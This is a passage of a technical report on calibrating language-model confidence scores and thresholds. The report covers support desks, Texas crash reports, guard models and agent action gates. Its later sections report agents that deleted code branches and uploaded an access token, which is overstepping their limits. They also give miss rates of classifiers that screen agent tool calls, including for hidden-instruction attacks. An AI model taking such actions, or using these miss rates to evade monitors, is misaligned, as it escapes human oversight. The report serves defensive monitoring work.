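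Islam reports that, at a 95% accuracy target, 58% to 60% of the banking messages could skip human review. At that rate, a desk with 50 labels would have about 30 accepted answers, and even if all 30 were right, the true error rate could be almost 10%. With 400 labels, it would have about 236 accepted answers, and if 12 of those (5%) were wrong, the true error rate could be as high as 8%. Fifty labels are therefore far too few to verify a threshold, though they may be enough to fit a temperature.

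The same caution applies to Saha's advice to replace the default threshold of 0.50. Saha tuned a threshold for each of the six decision models on only 100 conversation logs, aiming for the best F1 score with at least 80% precision and recall where possible. Perplexity's Decider, Liquid's d1-ultra and OpenAI's Decisions could meet both minimums. Tuning helped most for Liquid's smaller d1 and Cloudflare's Clef Flash, which couldn't meet both.

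Saha recommends five-fold cross-validation, which means choosing a threshold on four fifths of the logs, testing it on the rest, and repeating until every log has been used for testing. This removes most of the overestimate in performance that comes from tuning and testing on the same logs, but 100 logs still give less precise estimates than 1,000 would. If a model flagged 40 logs and 32 were real failures, its precision would be 80%, with a 95% interval from about 64% to 91%. The results are good evidence that a threshold of 0.50 can be a poor choice, but weak evidence about which model is best or what its threshold should be.

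### What a formal guarantee covers

Learn-then-Test lets a desk choose a threshold and certify it on the same labels. For each threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the target, and it keeps the threshold only if the data reject that hypothesis after a correction for the number of thresholds tested. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives an example with a target of 10%, ten fixed thresholds and a 10% chance that the guarantee fails. Even with no errors, a threshold needs 44 accepted answers to pass, compared with 22 for a single threshold chosen in advance.

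Conformal risk control makes a different promise. It limits the share of all messages that the system accepts and gets wrong. With n labelled messages and a target of α, the method computes

j = (n + 1) × α, rounded down

and sets the threshold low enough to accept as many messages as possible, but no more than j − 1 wrong answers. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* uses n = 300 and α = 0.065. This gives j = 19, so at most 18 wrong answers can be above the threshold.

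A new message can be accepted and answered wrongly only if its answer is among the 19 highest-scoring wrong answers in the combined set of 301 messages. If the new message is equally likely to be any of the 301, the chance of this is at most 19/301, or 6.3%. This proof holds for any model, however badly calibrated its scores are.

This guarantee limits wrong accepted answers as a share of all messages, not just the accepted ones. If the desk accepts answers to 150 of its 300 messages and 18 are wrong, the risk is 6%, within the 6.5% target, but the error rate among accepted answers is 12%. The guarantee is also an average over many possible labelled samples, so a threshold set from one unlucky sample can give a risk above the target. Learn-then-Test, by contrast, limits the error rate among accepted answers with a chosen probability. The term "conformal risk control" is sometimes used for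 this second kind of guarantee too. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses it for a procedure that limits errors among accepted answers, with a chosen probability of failure.

Conformal risk control assumes that the labelled and new messages are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A sample of last year's messages, or of escalated ones, breaks this assumption. Counting related messages separately can also overstate the sample size. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which sets thresholds for the fields of a software tool call, gives the same warning about fields from one episode, since they may be correlated. Ten messages from one customer about the same failed payout should count as closer to one label than to ten.

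In a cascade, a guarantee for each model doesn't guarantee the performance of the whole system. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) points out that each stage's contribution to the overall error rate depends on the share of cases it accepts and its error rate on them. If a cheap model accepts 70% of messages with a 4% error rate and a strong model handles the rest with a 20% error rate, they contribute 2.8 and 6 percentage points, so the system gets 8.8% of all messages wrong.

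### An audit on Texas crash reports

The most thorough public example of this kind of work is Rafe and Das's audit of Jev in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026). Police officers in Texas write a short account of each crash, which often includes details that the form's coded fields leave out. In a run that cost $30.22, Rafe and Das had Jev 1.13 answer 27 questions about each of 195,857 accounts, such as whether a driver had fallen asleep or was using a phone.

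Three trained coders then labelled 400 of the accounts for the 16 yes/no questions, without seeing Jev's answers. They judged what each account stated, not what had probably happened. Their work produced 2,416 usable judgments. A random sample would have contained very few uncertain cases, so Rafe and Das included more of them and used weights to restore the original mix. The weights make the estimates less precise, so the 2,416 judgments carry about as much information as 1,265 equally weighted ones.

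Jev's answers were good, with an F1 score of 0.908, but its probabilities were not calibrated. They averaged 4.8%, while the events occurred in 2.7% of cases. The ECE was 0.023, nearly as large as the base rate of 0.027.

Jev's scores were too high on average and also too moderate, which can both happen when events are rare. Suppose 970 of 1,000 accounts have a score of 0.02 and none of them mentions the event, while the other 30 have a score of 0.85 and 27 of them do. Both scores are too close to the middle, because the true rates are 0 and 0.90. But the overestimate for the 970 accounts outweighs the underestimate for the other 30, so the average score is 4.5% when the true rate is 2.7%.

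The fitted correction has the same form as Platt scaling:

log-odds of the true rate = 1.63 × (log-odds of Jev's score) − 0.82

It turns a score of 0.10 into 0.01, 0.50 into 0.31 and 0.95 into 0.98. It raises scores above about 0.79 and lowers scores below that. Nearly all the accounts score below 0.79, so the average score falls.

Rafe and Das fitted the recalibration on half the accounts and tested it on the other half, over 50 random splits. Each account had up to 16 judgments, so they kept all of an account's judgments in the same half. Platt scaling cut the ECE by a factor of 3.3, from 0.0231 to 0.0069, and isotonic regression did equally well. They also fitted a separate correction for each of the 11 questions with at least 20 positive labels. The median ECE fell from 0.026 to 0.003, and every question improved except vehicle defects, where the ECE rose slightly. The labelling took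 each coder about 3.4 hours.

#### Two frontier models on the same accounts

Rafe and Das also asked two general language models for a probability on each of the same questions.

| Model | F1 | ECE | Slope | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.908 | 0.0231 | 1.63 | 0.0045 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.967 | 0.0282 | 2.55 | 0.0025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.885 | 0.0027 | 0.98 | 0.0056 |

The slope is the multiplier in the fitted correction. A calibrated model has a slope of 1, and a higher slope means the scores are too moderate. GPT-5.6 Sol was close to calibrated without correction, but it had the lowest F1 and the worst Brier score. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest ECE, yet it also had the best Brier score because its scores separated the cases well. An operator with labels should prefer Claude's scores on this task, since recalibration can correct their scale. GPT's scores would be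 better for an operator who had to count events from the raw probabilities.

On Ibrahim and Zaki's social science tasks, by contrast, Fable 5.1 was much better calibrated than Jev.

#### The floor under rare events

Jev gives probabilities to two decimal places, and it never returned zero in 2.4 million answers to the yes/no questions. Its average score for any question was therefore at least 1%. If an event occurs in 0.5% of accounts, that average must be at least half a percentage point too high, however good the model is. Four of the nine factors that Rafe and Das could compare had base rates below 1%, according to the coded fields.

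Pregnancy is the clearest case. Jev gave only 0.12% of accounts a probability above 0.5, but its average probability was 1.18%, and 80% of that average came from accounts with the minimum score of 0.01. Recalibration can map a score of 0.01 to a lower probability, but it can't separate the accounts that share that score.

#### How many flagged records to review

For rare events, the usual limit on the error rate is almost useless. If 1% of accounts mention a medical emergency, a model that always answers "no" is wrong only 1% of the time and would pass a 5% limit without finding any emergencies. Rafe and Das therefore measure errors only among the records that Jev flags, those with a score above 0.5. They accept flagged records from the highest score down, as long as at least 90% of those accepted are correct. A person reviews the rest, and the share left for review is called the review budget.

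For all questions together, they chose the cut-off on half the accounts and measured the budget on the other half, where it was only 0.8% of flagged records. The accepted records were 90.6% correct, but the lower confidence bound was 84.4%, so the true accuracy could be below the 90% target. They left out 49 cases that the coders disputed or found unclear. Counting all 49 as errors would raise the budget to 6.9%.

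The budget also doesn't account for events the model misses. For vehicle defects, no flagged records needed review because 96% of the flags were correct, but Jev found only 54% of the defects. An operator who cares about misses should also have people check a random sample of the records the model didn't flag.

Retuning the 0.50 threshold didn't help much here. None of the ten questions with a stable tuned threshold across both halves of the data gained as much as 0.05 in F1. The question about unbelted occupants seemed to gain 0.42, but it had only five positive labels, so the tuned threshold mostly fitted noise. Saha found larger gains with other models on a different task. Both results support checking the default threshold before changing it.

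#### Which labels to trust

The results depended heavily on where the labels came from. When Rafe and Das used the official coded fields as the truth, essentially every flagged record had to be reviewed to reach 90% precision on eight of the nine factors. With the coders' labels, all nine factors needed less review. For drug use, Cohen's kappa was 0.48 between Jev and the coded field, but 0.96 between Jev and the coders. The coded fields often omit things that the officer wrote down, so many of Jev's apparent errors were correct answers. A support desk that uses its old routing records as labels could have the same problem if staff sometimes handled messages that belonged to another team.

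Calibrated probabilities are also useful for counting, because their sum estimates the number of events. Rafe and Das added up recalibrated scores and estimated that the accounts contain 10,747 links per year between an injury or fatal crash and one of the nine factors, beyond the 28,057 in the coded fields. For phone use, the estimate adds 1,334 crashes to the 732 already coded. Of the flags missing from the coded fields, the coders confirmed 90% for phone use but only 15% for unbelted occupants, so the estimate for unbelted occupants isn't credible.

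### When the average hides a bad subgroup

The review budget was 0.8% across all 16 questions, but it was zero for six of them and 72% for wrong-way driving. An agency that applied the overall figure to every question would accept far too many false reports of wrong-way driving.

Averages can hide miscalibration in the same way, as they did when one study of Jev pooled several benchmarks. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two equally large groups of answers, all with a confidence of 0.8. In one group 65% are right and in the other 95%, so the average is 80% and the scores look calibrated. If the first group were messages about refunds and the second messages about passwords, the desk would accept all of them at a threshold of 0.75, although it should review every refund message.

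Multicalibration requires the scores to be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, describe an algorithm that works by repeated patching:

1. Round all scores to a grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on.
2. For every combination of a group and a score, compute the gap between the score and the share of right answers.
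3. Find the combination where the squared gap, multiplied by the share of all cases it covers, is largest.
4. Add the gap to the scores in that combination and round again.
5. Repeat until the weighted error in every group is below a tolerance α.

If 60% of refund messages with a score of 0.8 are classified correctly, the algorithm lowers their scores to 0.6. It then has to repeat the check, because some of those messages may also belong to another group, such as messages from new customers, and the change may have disturbed that group's calibration. The algorithm stops in fewer than 4/α² rounds. Since the same score can become 0.6 in one group and 0.9 in another, multicalibration can also improve the ranking.

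Text doesn't come with ready-made groups, so Detommaso and colleagues created them by clustering prompts with similar embeddings and by having the language model answer yes/no questions about each prompt. A support desk could also form groups from information it already has, such as the predicted team, the language or the type of account.

The main difficulty is having too few labels. If a group makes up 5% of 1,000 labelled messages, it has 50 labels, or an average of five for each of ten scores. The algorithm may then fit noise. Detommaso and colleagues reduce this risk by correcting together all of a group's scores above or below some level, so that each correction uses more labels.

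Manggala and colleagues use groups that don't overlap and prove how far a corrected score can be from the true rate in its group. With N labels in total, at least b in each combination of group and score range, and a probability δ that the guarantee fails, the largest error is

ε = √( ln(2N / (bδ)) / (2(b − 1)) )

For N = 5,000, b = 400 and δ = 0.01, ε is about 0.10. At 400 labels per combination, 5,000 labels are enough for twelve combinations, such as four teams with three score ranges each. This ε is a worst-case bound, and ordinary estimates need fewer labels. For example, with 100 labels and a true rate of 0.8, the standard error is 0.04.

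When a group has few labels, data from the other groups can help set its correction. One version of Manggala and colleagues' method fits a Platt-style correction with a separate slope and shift for each group, but pulls these towards the overall values when the group is small. They tested it on the stated confidence of Mistral, an open language model, using a broad knowledge test. The average calibration error within groups fell from 0.64 to 0.15, while a single Platt correction reduced it to 0.26.

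The desk can also give each group its own threshold. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* does this for different types of field in a tool call, each with its own risk limit, and pools high-risk types that can't be certified individually. At the support desk, the busiest teams would each get their own threshold and the rest would share one.

### Can an operator avoid labelling a sample?

An operator with no labels for its task can borrow a correction from other tasks, as Geuter and colleagues and Ibrahim and Zaki did with some success. But a borrowed correction can move the scores in the wrong direction. Jev was overconfident on Islam's banking messages, so its scores there needed to be less extreme, while its scores on the crash reports needed to be more extreme. Applying either task's correction to the other would have made the scores worse.

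A few labelled examples in the prompt reduce this risk. Dhar and colleagues built CalibFormer, a small model with 0.61 million parameters, to adjust the language model's confidence using these examples. As the language model reads the prompt, it computes a probability for each possible label of every example after the first, based on the examples before it. CalibFormer compares these predictions with the correct labels in the prompt. If the language model gave high probabilities to wrong labels for several examples, CalibFormer lowers the confidence score for its answer to the new message.

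CalibFormer was trained once, on three language models and ten tasks, and then applied without changes to four other models and new tasks. The table shows average ECE with randomly chosen examples. The middle column gives the ECE for the better of two ways to fit a temperature on the same examples.

| Model | Raw | Temperature from the prompt's examples | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
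| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.209 | 0.075 | 0.055 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.049 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122 | 0.067 | 0.045 |

The tests with Gemini used only five to eight examples per prompt. For every model except Qwen, most of the improvement came from fitting a temperature, which an operator can do without CalibFormer.

CalibFormer did less well when Phi-4-mini had to decide whether to call a tool. ECE fell from 0.364 to 0.131, which is still high, and temperature scaling did slightly better. CalibFormer can also make a well-calibrated model slightly worse, as it did for Qwen on spotting counterfactual statements in product reviews. It works only for classification, and it needs the label probabilities for every example, although estimates from 20 samples were accurate enough in a test with Phi-4-mini.

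CalibFormer comes with no guarantee. A desk that uses it doesn't need labels for recalibration, but it must still check at least 59 accepted answers, and find them all correct, to show that its error rate is below 5%.

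## Do the scores hold up on new inputs and over chains of agent actions?

A threshold that works on last month's messages can fail on next month's, because calibration usually gets worse when the inputs change. Recalibrating on the old messages doesn't prevent this. Agents, which are language models that act by running commands or calling other software, add two problems. Harmful actions are rare, so most alarms are false, and errors can build up over many steps.

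### When the inputs change

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs and on records of online ads, then made the test data less and less like the training data. They distorted the photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They replaced a growing share of the entries in the ad records with random ones. The table shows the median ECE across the altered versions, with the upper quartile in brackets.

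| Data | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ten networks averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 0.127 (0.288) | 0.049 (0.180) | 0.037 (0.110) |
| Large photographs | 0.102 (0.164) | 0.072 (0.129) | 0.032 (0.053) |
| Ads | 0.097 (0.135) | 0.113 (0.149) | 0.100 (0.141) |

The researchers fitted each temperature on unaltered data. Temperature scaling still helped on the distorted photographs, although ECE rose steeply as the distortion grew. On the ads, it was worse than no correction. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks worked best on the photographs but didn't lower ECE on the ads. It also takes ten times as much computation as running one network, though five networks gave most of the benefit.

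Inputs that belong to none of the known classes are a harder case. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mix that included DNA from 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right. A classifier trained to route support tickets to four teams would have the same problem with fraud reports if none of those teams handled fraud.

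*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* tested 11 language models and found that they were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. So if a new product brings harder messages, accuracy will probably fall more than confidence. Training doesn't reliably fix this, since the confidence that Yax and colleagues trained followed consistency instead of accuracy on unfamiliar topics.

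*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to decision models, states that calibration generally degrades faster than accuracy when the data shift. It illustrates this with a worked example but leaves open how quickly models trained with TypeSafe's method lose their calibration.

### Models that screen prompts and replies

A guard model labels the prompts sent to a chatbot, or the chatbot's replies, as safe or unsafe. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on public datasets, using the token probabilities of the two labels. The table shows four of the nine. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, and MD-Judge had the lowest on replies.

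| Guard model | Screens | Average ECE | Range across datasets | Average ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | Prompts | 0.285 | 0.090 to 0.681 | 0.263 |
| Llama-Guard3 | Prompts | 0.161 | 0.076 to 0.334 | 0.161 |
| WildGuard | Prompts | 0.144 | 0.044 to 0.338 | 0.140 |
| MD-Judge | Replies | 0.114 | 0.077 to 0.177 | 0.145 |

The range of errors across datasets matters more than the average here, because an operator who had tested WildGuard only on its best dataset would have expected an error of 0.044 but could have had one of 0.338 on another. The temperature came from one small set of prompts, and applying it to the other datasets hardly helped and made MD-Judge worse.

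One problem is that a guard model's score for a reply can partly reflect the prompt. When Liu and colleagues replaced every reply with a blank, which is harmless after any prompt, Llama-Guard3's average probability that the reply was safe was 0.63 after safe prompts but only 0.16 after unsafe ones. Deliberately crafted inputs can also shift a guard model's score, so good calibration on ordinary traffic doesn't guarantee good calibration under attack.

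Newer guard models are somewhat better calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, 0.0875. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate models compared, but their confidence was less reliable. Adding a correctness predictor may not solve the problem either. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained predictors of whether a guard model's decision was right and tested them on 13 datasets not used in training. The predictors did better than assuming that the guard model was always right, but their lowest ECE was 0.206.

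New inputs can also send reviewers far more cases than planned. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard model with a threshold chosen to give at least 80% coverage on development data. On three unfamiliar benchmarks, coverage fell to between 34% and 42%. A company that had planned for 200 reviews per 1,000 cases would have needed about 580 to 660. Accuracy on the accepted cases can still look excellent, because the model accepts only the easy ones. Chuang, Yu and colleagues found that thresholds for question answering kept roughly their intended coverage on new datasets, so coverage seems to carry over for some kinds of task and not others.

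Similarly, a gate that blocks harmful prompts may have a different false alarm rate on new inputs. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that the harmless prompts in curated datasets can differ a lot from what real users type. A threshold set to block 1% of the harmless curated prompts may block a very different share of harmless prompts from real users.

### Rewording and silent updates

A score should barely change when customers phrase the same request differently. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guard models' safety scores varied across paraphrases, and that smaller models' scores varied more.

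Microsoft's *The Agentic Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that paraphrasing or reordering the options never changed the answer of the company's own decision model, Microsoft-Decision-1, and that an average of 1.3% of answers changed across all the alterations tested. These figures cover only changes in the answer, but a change in the score can also affect routing. If rewording a message lowers its score for billing from 0.97 to 0.90, the answer is still billing, but with a threshold of 0.95 the message now goes to a person. An operator can check for this by rewording a hundred saved messages and counting how many cross the threshold.

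The provider may also update a model without changing its name. There seems to be little published evidence on how much these updates change confidence scores, but the differences between known models suggest the effect could be large. Updating a chatbot can also affect the calibration of the guard model that checks its replies, even if the guard model stays the same. On replies to adversarial prompts, Llama-Guard2 had an ECE of 0.058 when the replies came from one chatbot (Qwen) and 0.394 when they came from another (Zephyr). A company that switches chatbots should therefore retest its guard model too.

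The simplest precaution is to request a fixed version of the model, if the provider offers one. Otherwise, the support desk could send the same 200 saved messages to the model every morning and compare the answers and scores with the previous day's, which needs no labels. Some answers may change even if the model hasn't. Jev's rate of up to 1.33% between identical runs would mean up to about three changes in 200. If 15 answers changed overnight, or the average score jumped, the desk should assume the model has changed and check the threshold again on labelled messages.

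### Letting a score approve an agent's actions

Companies already use these scores to gate agents. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* quotes an engineer at Datadog, a maker of monitoring software. Datadog's agents write shell commands to fix technical faults, and the API scores each command's risk before it runs. The engineer says the API's accuracy is comparable to frontier models' and its 95th-percentile response time is 40 times shorter. Box, which stores business documents, says it sends low-confidence cases to reviewers. It also says the API chose routes about five times faster with the same accuracy on 30 insurance certificates.

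These are customers' statements in the seller's own announcement, and they include no error rates. Thirty cases are also too few to show that an error rate is low.

Microsoft's post describes such a gate. Before an agent acts, software sends the decision model the user's task, the text the agent has read and the proposed action. The model answers five questions, including whether the action is within the task, whether it is destructive, and whether it comes from instructions hidden in something the agent read. Ordinary code then compares the model's probabilities with thresholds and allows the action, asks a person or blocks it. In one example, the user asks for a $45 refund and the agent proposes $450. The design also includes a fixed rule check that doesn't depend on the model, and a rule that no refund may exceed the order total would block this one.

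Anthropic uses model-based classifiers for a similar purpose in Claude Code, its coding agent. In one incident Anthropic logged, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier now checks each tool call by default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

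### Why most alarms are false

Suppose agents issue 1,000,000 commands, of which 1,000 are harmful. A gate catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The flagged commands are then

0.95 × 1,000 + 0.02 × 999,000 = 950 + 19,980 = 20,930

Only 950 of the flagged commands, or 4.5%, are harmful, and the gate lets another 50 harmful commands through. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless commands, 98% of the commands flagged by the same gate would be harmful, because the base rate of harmful commands is higher.

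A gate with so many false alarms can still be worthwhile. If a review costs $1 and a harmful command costs $1,000, the reviews cost $20,930 and the missed commands $50,000, or about $71,000 in total. Running everything unchecked would cost $1,000,000, and so would reviewing everything. But the savings depend on reviewers staying alert through 21 false alarms for every real one. If they approve 10% of the harmful commands out of habit, another 95 get through, nearly twice the 50 that the gate missed.

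Anthropic's own measurements make the calculation more realistic. gu-log (2026) reports that the full system wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions. Here are both gates applied to the same million commands.

| | Example gate | Claude Code's reported rates |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful commands caught | 950 | 830 |
| False alarms | 19,980 | 3,996 |
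| Harmful share of flagged commands | 4.5% | 17% |
| Harmful commands passed | 50 | 170 |

Anthropic's first stage alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5%. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4% but raised the miss rate on 1,000 synthetic data thefts from 1.8% to 5.7%. The 17% figure is also uncertain because it is based on only 52 overeager actions, and the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%.

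The miss rate also depends on which actions the gate checks. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which the permitted and forbidden targets were deliberately similar. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped (81%) and wrongly stopped 22 of the 111 others. The test consisted of borderline cases, so this doesn't contradict the 17% miss rate, but an operator whose agents often face ambiguous instructions shouldn't plan on a rate that low.

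### Ten steps in a row

If a task has ten steps, each is right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole task succeeds with a probability of

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

Getting a ten-step task right 95% of the time would require each step to be right about 99.5% of the time. Overconfidence also compounds across steps. If the scores average 0.98 but only 95% of steps are right, the operator will expect 82% of tasks to succeed when only 60% do.

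Errors in the same task are rarely independent, so an operator has to measure the success of whole tasks instead of multiplying the scores of the steps. If each of ten steps is right 98% of the time, anywhere from 80% to 98% of tasks can succeed. The figure is 98% if all the errors fall in the same 2% of tasks, for example because a single misunderstanding spoils all ten steps. It is 80% if no task has more than one wrong step. Both figures assume that one wrong step ruins the task, so an agent that notices and fixes its mistakes can do better.

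Shared causes of error do more damage when one step is supposed to check another. Two independent checks that each miss 5% of harmful commands would together miss 0.25%. If both use the same model and have the same blind spot, they could miss the full 5%. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) points out that when agents pass work along a chain, the next agent uses the confidence score automatically, so a miscalibrated score can bias everything that follows.

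### Can an agent predict its own failure?

An operator could avoid the arithmetic by asking the agent how likely the whole task is to succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three coding agents on 100 software tasks. A second agent built on the same model made the forecast, either before the attempt or after seeing the finished code. In a third version, the prompt told the second agent to look for bugs before making its forecast.

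| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast after the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC, before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, after the attempt | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| ECE, after the attempt | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE, after looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

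The forecasts were far too high and barely better than chance at separating successes from failures. Seeing the finished code didn't help, perhaps because plausible-looking code is reassuring. With only 100 tasks, the margins of error are too wide to say which kind of forecast ranks best.

Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. It lowered GPT's forecasts for successes and failures by almost the same amount, which ordinary recalibration could have done with less compute. Platt scaling reduced GPT's ECE to 0.01, but with an AUROC of 0.58, the rescaled forecasts are probably all fairly close to 35%. That would make them almost useless for routing, even though they are calibrated.

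Forecasts made during the attempt were no better at warning of failure. Claude's average forecast of success fell from 58% at the one-quarter mark to 17% at the three-quarter mark, and it fell slightly more in the attempts that succeeded. Asking several models wouldn't have helped much either. Before the attempt, all three agreed on success or failure for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Newer models may well forecast better, but an operator would need to test this before relying on it.

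Training helps more than prompting. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter agent on recorded attempts at text games and online shopping. After each step the agent stated its confidence, which a proper scoring rule compared with the task's final outcome, not with whether the step looked right. AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. The 10% of steps with the highest confidence led to success about 4.3 times as often as the average step.

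Most of this gain came from identifying hard tasks. The trained agent's score predicted from the first step which tasks it would fail, but was much worse at separating good attempts from bad ones at the same task. The score would therefore be more useful for deciding which tasks to give to a person than for deciding when to interrupt an attempt.

Two other studies suggest how to improve the scores. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that the calibration of stated confidence depends on the type of tool the agent uses, so an agent that both searches the web and runs code may need a separate correction for each. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) fits its correction using features of the whole attempt, such as how uncertain the early steps were and how confidence changed between steps. It reports that the correction carries over to new tasks without retraining.

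### Safeguards that don't depend on the score

Limits on an agent's permissions work even when the confidence score is wrong. Read-only access to the production database would have stopped the attempts in Anthropic's log to alter the database's structure. Similarly, an agent can't upload a token it doesn't have. OpenAI combines automatic review of its own long-running agents with sandboxing (running them in a closed-off environment), separate identities for agents, and records of what they do.

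Errors do less harm when actions can be undone. The support desk could hold every refund for an hour before paying it, or move deleted files to a folder that it empties after 30 days. This also lowers the cost threshold, so the desk can automate more cases. Some actions, such as sending a customer's data to a stranger, can't be usefully undone and should need approval whatever the score.

Drift checks compare recent inputs with the ones used to set the threshold. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) gives each familiar kind of input its own threshold. Unfamiliar inputs, and all inputs after a drift alarm, get the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on familiar data and the other on stand-ins for shifted data. The alarm can therefore only make the system more cautious. The method doesn't treat unfamiliar inputs as likely errors, because some are easy and some familiar-looking inputs get confident wrong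 answers. Even the stricter threshold may be too loose for a kind of input that resembles neither dataset.

Drift checks also miss changes in what counts as right. If the company moves failed payouts from billing to the technical team, the messages and scores look the same, but sending them to billing is now wrong. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) describes a new Datadog feature that compares versions of an agent on live traffic. Such comparisons also miss these changes unless someone records which outcomes were right.

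Random audits of accepted cases catch a rise in the error rate. Suppose the desk accepts 600 messages a day and a person checks a random 2% of them, which is 12 a day or 240 in 20 working days. In that time, the auditor would expect to find about 7 mistakes if the error rate were 3% and about 24 if it were 10%, so a serious decline would be obvious within a month. The sample has to be random because checking only low-scoring cases would miss errors that received high scores.

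Audits are much less effective for rare harm. In the example of a million commands, the gate passed about 979,000, including 50 harmful ones. Auditing a random 1% of those means checking nearly 9,800 commands for only a 39% chance of finding any of the 50. The operator can improve those odds by also checking the riskiest commands that passed, but the audit then depends on the score again. Strict permissions avoid this problem because they prevent the harm without anyone having to find it.
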